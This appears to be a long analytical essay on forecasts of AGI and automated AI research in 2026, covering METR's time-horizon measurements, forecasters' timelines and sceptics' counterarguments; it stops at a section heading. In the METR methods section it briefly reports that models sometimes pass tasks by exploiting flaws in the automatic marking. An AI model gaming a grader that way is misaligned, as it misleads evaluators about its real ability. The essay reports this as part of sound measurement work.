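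Even if the bend is real, AI may not have caused it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation. That makes the acceleration weaker evidence for a feedback loop, since one successful round of investment does not automatically produce the next. Pachocki still thinks a loop could start soon. AI has already contributed to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. The comparison is uncertain because a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas a new training method needs experiments, which take time and computing power. Pachocki grants that pretraining relies more on experiments, but replies that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

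### Whether anything stands in the way

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months. But the argument for full substitution requires that there be no such bottleneck for several years, including at companies METR has not visited.

METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current one. Readers can't check the analysis because Anthropic removed it, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). OpenAI expects possible limits, since tasks that are hard to automate could take up more and more of its researchers' time, and computing power could become scarcer as other constraints ease.

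Most forecasters think the main remaining limit is "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better at this than their agents. One of them told the company that this might not last long, and people who hold the short-timeline view would say the same. They add that models have already got past many of the barriers critics named. That is true, but we would see the same record if models were about to reach a barrier they could not get past.

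The argument also has to show that automating AI research would lead to automating other jobs. AI researchers work on computers, and much of their work gives quick results. This is less true of nurses and sales managers. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project answer that an automated researcher would soon build systems that can do the other jobs too. That assumes such systems require only better research, and not, for example, years of data from hospitals.

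### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), gave new forecasts after reading METR's assessment. They and others are forecasting different things:

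| Forecaster | What the system must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
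| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher, as above | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years from September 2026 |
| Altman | AGI | By 2030 |

Altman's date is an earlier prediction, which TechSpot recalled in September. Amodei wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, expects this to speed up Google's work further within a year, according to the blog post *2027* (2026). Neither gave a date for AGI.

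The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is less demanding than it sounds, because it compares AI alone with people alone. A company could have such a system and still get better results by using both. OpenAI's goal is less demanding still, because people would supervise the AI. Even the most capable system in the table, which automates all white-collar work, would leave builders and nurses with jobs, at least until somebody built suitable robots.

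One report caused a large change in the forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the figure the group now takes from METR. One way to get 1.7 is to add 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9 to a baseline of 1. The same calculation gives about 1.3 from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers.

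The group checked its conclusion with several methods, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods are not independent, because nearly all of them extend some recent trend at Anthropic. One extends the speed-up that staff report. It assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals, and calculates when it will reach a chosen level. Suppose, for illustration, that the level is 100 times:

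| True speed-up today | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 13 months | 25 months |
| 4 times | 20 months | 40 months |

If staff overstate their speed-up threefold, the date comes seven months later at the faster rate. If the doubling also takes twice as long, the date comes more than two years later. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the speed-up or the doubling time well.

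The group's past record is a reason to treat its forecasts with some caution, but not to dismiss them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable targets had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They now believe that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

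## The view that such systems are far off or will spread slowly

People doubt these forecasts for two different reasons. Some think current systems lack something essential, and that machines will keep failing at certain kinds of work until somebody supplies it. Others think ability is no longer the main limit, because firms, regulators and workers will need decades to adjust to what AI can already do. Evidence against one position may not weaken the other. For example, an AI-assisted proof of a famous conjecture counts against the claim that machines cannot reason, but it is little help in predicting how soon hospitals will change.

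### Dependable reasoning

Gary Marcus's main complaint is that language models are unreliable. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus to the Nature article by Chen and colleagues, argues that high benchmark scores, which companies can often game, are not evidence of real-world flexibility. Marcus also predicts that AI will do best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of Astra's release, he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

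In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026) called this amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* but compared it to Deep Blue's win at chess. Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, had guided the work for months. He and Claude relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years, and biology and business have nothing comparable.

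The point about human guidance is only partly right. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said he steered the work to the right setting, but that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also found the 250,000-page proof inelegant. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

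Marcus's point about checking is stronger, and some of his opponents agree with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This alarms him because AI research is one of the things people can test. He and Marcus roughly agree on which tasks AI will do well, but disagree about how much important work those tasks include.

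Marcus also expects models to keep making things up. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51%. The two tests must count very different things, but both show that hallucinations have become much less frequent but have not stopped. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged the argument that things are improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the investment.

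Employers also can't decide whether to trust a system from its average error rate alone. Suppose two agents each process 90% of invoices correctly. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, so the firm can send those to a person. The other fails at random, so somebody has to check every invoice. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Marcus raises the same concern when he objects that METR's best-known figure requires only a 50% success rate.

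### Models of the physical world

LeCun thinks AI still lacks an understanding of the physical world. When Elon Musk said the Riemann proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas car companies have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

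NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes two good replies from readers, that a 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to the first driving lesson and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. But a car that drives well in some cities is still short of level 5, and household robots are much further behind. In July 2026 a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in and 40% at sealing a plastic bag, according to *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

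LeCun's prediction about physical work has therefore held up so far. That matters for builders and carers, but most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill. His broader claim, that machines also need this understanding for human-like thinking, looks weaker than it did in 2024, because systems that can barely replace a light bulb have helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century.

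### Learning from little data, and originality

Joscha Bach thinks AI still lacks one ability it needs for general intelligence, which is learning well from little data. It is hard to say which tasks current systems would fail at if he is right, because a system that learns inefficiently may still learn to do the work. The most natural prediction is that they will be poor at learning from their own experience.

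AI systems are no longer poor at learning over short periods. In April 2026 Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. Five months later, Astra achieved a near-perfect score on the test. It is less certain that AI systems can learn well over longer periods. In July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with repeated attempts, and found that they struggled. Those results predate Astra.

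Ben Goertzel thinks that what AI still lacks is originality. Astra saved him time, but he told Musser that it lacked a creative spark. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), he described AI art as a sophisticated remix of existing styles, but expected new methods to change that within the year. He also expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems in 2026, so the Riemann proof does not contradict his view.

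The proof makes "originality" harder to define. Alpöge says Claude proposed a step that he expected would astonish other mathematicians. However, The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work, which he compared to strip-mining. Tao was judging a huge proof that people could not yet follow, and the shorter version may teach them more. If it does, the claim that AI lacks originality will apply mainly to writing and art, where no program can check the result, a view close to Marcus's.

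### How earlier predictions turned out

Several sceptical predictions failed in 2026, but so did some confident ones in the other direction.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal | Litt conceded by August 2026 |
| Tao said in October 2026 not to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050 | Alpöge and Claude announced one in November 2026 |
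| Marcus said no single system would do more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct by his own count, which was still about zero in September 2026 |
| Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Wrong, and he now predicts superhuman ability at all digital work by the end of 2027 |
| A forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | Wrong, though the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, fell in 2026 |

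Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* tells Litt's story, and *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction and the one about the Millennium problem. The sceptics' most clearly wrong predictions were about mathematics, where a computer can check the work. That fits Marcus's boundary, but it also shows how quickly AI can progress in a field inside it.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

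Marcus and Miles Brundage turned their disagreement into a bet in December 2024, which runs to the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which exclude physical ones so that the result would not depend on robots. They say that four suit ordinary adults, two need expert ability and four push the limits of the most proficient people, and the list follows that order.

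| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and discuss its plot and characters |
| | Do the same for a new novel |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases |
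| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| Most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help |
| | Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

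If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it cannot, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he puts his chance of winning above 20/22, or about 91%. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided it would require no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The same system need not do every task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

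In early September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Marcus is one of the two bettors, and his count looks harsh on at least two tasks. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about half as many moves as a typical person, although those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. Since then, Alpöge and Claude have put their own proof into computer-checkable form. The bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one success is not enough, but it suggests that the proof task is within reach.

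Brundage could lose the bet even if AI does well. The two easier groups contain six tasks, so AI needs all six and two of the hardest four. If checking proofs is one of those two, the other must be a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. Mowshowitz, who is no sceptic, wrote in late November that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. The Riemann proof probably fails the discovery task because Alpöge was so heavily involved. The bet may therefore depend on whether AI makes a major discovery almost alone by the end of 2027, a stricter requirement than most definitions of AGI set. An early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

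### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI lacking some ingredient. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the idea that it is like a separate species. The word "normal" is misleading. In a talk at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and said that he and Kapoor were not AI sceptics.

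Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from a new ability to a changed economy into four stages, each with its own pace. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers improve what models can do | Better language models |
| Products | Companies build tools that people can use | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Users find out how to work with the tools | A shift from casual "vibe coding" to more careful ways of directing agents |
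| Adaptation | Firms, training and laws change to suit the technology | Perhaps software made for each team, with no need for software companies |

Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades, and said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power, which brought little benefit. It took them about 40 years to work out that electricity could be delivered wherever a machine stood, so they could arrange the whole factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired people.

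Even if AI becomes enormously capable, growth can remain ordinary if firms are slow to reorganise around it. Suppose reorganising doubles a firm's output. This would add an average of about 3.5% a year to growth if the whole economy took 20 years to reorganise, and about 1.8% if it took 40.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in safety-critical work, where they think organisational and regulatory limits will keep use decades behind ability. Even if a diagnostic system scores well on an examination, a hospital has to know how it fails, who is responsible when it does, and whether the regulator will allow it before using it widely. Marcus's reliability problem therefore also delays adoption, even of systems that are better than people on average.

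There is some evidence that ability improves gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found mostly a "rising tide" of broad, steady gains rather than "crashing waves", or sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in late 2025. This supports the expectation that people will see the change coming, but not the view that it is far off, because if the trend continues, models will do most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030.

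The argument about adoption is harder to test, and the comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their premises, whereas a firm can use a coding agent over its existing internet connection. New firms can also organise around AI from the start and take customers from older ones.

Narayanan said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes the future unlike the past. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This exception has become more important since METR's assessment of Anthropic in October. It also narrows his disagreement with the AI Futures Project, since an automated researcher might invent better products within months and still be unable to change the rules for licensing doctors.

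Adoption does not depend on model releases either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people, because one product reveals little about the direction of AI. By the same reasoning, the Riemann proof should have little effect on their thesis. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be why people read it, but it is not a reason to think the essay is wrong.

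### Whether AI workers would need a reorganised firm

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor uses Aschenbrenner's idea of a drop-in remote worker. Factories designed around steam took 40 years to redesign for electric power, but offices are already designed around people, who read documents, join meetings and ask colleagues questions. An agent that could do all of this would fit into the existing office as a new employee does, so the firm could skip the redesign.

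Narayanan says the idea of a "drop-in replacement" failed for electricity. This comparison doesn't rule out a drop-in AI agent, because the proposed agent, unlike an electric generator, could learn how a particular factory worked. A stronger objection is that no such agent exists yet, so this part of the case for slow spread does depend on a missing ability. The agent would have to pick up a firm's habits over weeks and cope with vague instructions, which current systems do poorly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

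Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also thinks that raw intelligence was not the bottleneck outside mathematics, and that models needed domain knowledge, context and know-how, among other things. Unlike Narayanan, Wang expects AI to overcome such limits soon by automating its own improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Wang could be right about context, since an agent with access to a firm's files can read them quickly. But where the law requires a qualified person to sign a document, that requirement would remain a bottleneck even if an agent could do the rest of the job perfectly.

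### Surveys of researchers

AI researchers as a group have expected AGI much later than the companies do. In a large survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median dates for an even chance were 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The answers from one year earlier were 2060 and 2164, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

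The same review explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. They asked about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would stop them doing every occupation, so the two dates should be close together.

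The wording probably led people to imagine different things. "Every task" may suggest a list of separate problems, while "occupation" suggests the whole working day of a surgeon or teacher. Some respondents may also have thought that a job is more than its tasks, a serious position that they could not express in answering the question about tasks. A single survey median is weak evidence for a date when changing a noun can move the median by 69 years.

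An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), shows the same sensitivity. It found a median estimate of 2040–2050 for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and 2075 for a nine-in-ten chance. It defined this as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower standard than beating people at every task, yet the range for an even chance includes 2047.

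The survey by Grace and colleagues was still the most recent large one in early 2026, but its respondents answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power now put AGI earlier, in the 2030s. Those methods also use different definitions, and traders have no special insight into research. But the 13-year shift between two surveys a year apart suggests that researchers change their minds quickly when AI improves, so a new survey would probably give an earlier date than 2047.

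## How long a task AI agents can finish on their own

Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years and sceptics often argue over the same chart, METR's record of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. In METR's tests, the best model's time horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time when they worked alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

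Both results can be correct, because METR and OpenAI used different tasks and probably counted different people's working time.

### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file of commands from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

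METR first hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They get much the same instructions and tools as the agents and are asked to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times for a task, someone estimates its length.

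Each model then attempts every task several times in a harness, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the marking, so METR's staff review suspicious attempts and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve that links each model's success to the length of the task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β so that the curve fits the model's results as closely as possible. The probability of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

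The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not the agent, and it does not mean that the model has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

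METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the next step depends on what has already failed.

### Extending the curve to 99%

Many employers would want an agent to succeed far more often than 80% of the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but anyone can calculate one from its 50% and 80% horizons. For GPT-5, METR originally put these at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes respectively, as tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

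At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), with times in minutes. That gives:

1/β = ln(137/25) / ln 4 = 1.70 / 1.39 = 1.23

β is therefore about 0.81, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the horizon is 137 × (1/99)^1.23, or about half a minute.

The table repeats the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, using METR's March 2026 figures of 11 hours 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

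| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% (calculated) | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% (calculated) | 29 seconds | 19 seconds |

The last row implies that Opus 4.6 is less dependable than GPT-5 on very short tasks, although its 50% horizon is five times as long. This is more likely an error in the calculation than a real difference between the models. GPT-5's two figures come from an older set of tasks, and until March 2026 a mistake in METR's fitting made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the horizons at high success rates.

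The larger problem is that a few failures on very easy tasks can change the whole curve. METR (2026) showed this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper when it no longer had to fit the easy failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Based on those rounded figures, the 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to nearly four minutes.

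An agent might also fail one trivial task in a hundred for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction. It would then have no 99% horizon, however good it became at long tasks. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the published ones. That seems plausible, but an employer who needs 99% reliability would learn more by testing an agent on the employer's own work.

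### The record since 2019

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They calculated that if the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress has been faster than that. The older figures in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

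| Model | Release or test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours, after METR revised its tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

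The figures became less certain as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because horizons rose for recent models and fell for older ones, progress looked faster.

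Even so, METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, in a comment that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In one example from METR's March analysis, removing the public tasks cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

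The interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR declined to give precise estimates above that length. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new version of its task set on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes a warning that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The new version adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement, at which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that the best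 models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

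If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a horizon of one working month around the spring of 2027, at least a year and a half earlier than the 2025 paper projected.

METR's title probably reflects the difficulty of timing people on long tasks. Timing ten people on a single 200-hour task would take 2,000 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the timings in the 2025 paper. METR can add longer tasks by estimating their length instead of timing people, but then the longest horizons depend on untested estimates.

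*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says the central question is how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Gary Marcus expects AI to struggle with that kind of work.

### How good the tasks and timings are

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. Witkin's main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, mostly for reasons METR had already listed. A program marks every task, so METR has to leave out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few limit the agent's resources, and few penalise mistakes.

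METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and compares that horizon to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than an experienced employee, could do in eight hours. To test how much realism matters, Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and surroundings that change while the agent works. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved about as fast on those as on the cleaner ones.

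That is a good partial reply, because it suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon without changing how fast it grows, at least within METR's own set of tasks. But even the messiest of those tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the result may not hold for work that has neither.

Witkin also objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's testers were mostly graduates of leading universities. They made more than 800 timed attempts for the 2025 paper, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

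METR has tried to work out how much errors in measuring task length matter. It found that 80% of individual timings fall within about three times a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within four times. Errors of that size tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task can easily rank among the longest when its length is overestimated. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

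Other errors make time horizons look too short. METR leaves out failed human attempts, so a task can look quick even if half the people who try it fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

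The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin therefore has a strong case against reading "12 hours" literally, but a weaker one against the trend. However, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make those tasks look too short and cause the chart to understate recent progress.

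Equal doublings in time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On this evidence, some early doublings required little improvement in the models, and the later ones represent more progress than they appear to.

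Marcus's objection to the 50% bar is harder to settle. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which in 2025 were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends largely on how easily somebody can check the result. If an agent gets an eight-hour task wrong, for example, a person may have to spend eight hours doing it themselves, on top of the time spent checking the agent's attempt.

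| Time to check the agent's work | Person's average time at 50% success | Person's average time at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 4.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 5.6 hours |

An agent that fails half the time still saves a person almost half the day if its work is quick to check, but it saves nothing if checking is slow. Marcus's objection is strongest for work such as legal research, where finding an error can take as long as doing the task.

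The last common complaint is that the chart covers little besides software. METR later added "Software" to the paper's title, making it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several powers of ten, so a model with a week-long horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another occupation.

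### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In 2026 AI companies began to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. OpenAI reported in November that the success of agents working without help had risen sharply since March:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In broader categories, success rates for August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

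Agents did surprisingly badly at some of the programming, given that coding is among their strongest areas in benchmarks. OpenAI's systems are large and private, and a change that works in isolation can break something elsewhere. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Google DeepMind published similar data covering a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from this data that Google's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes.

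### Why the benchmark figures are so much longer

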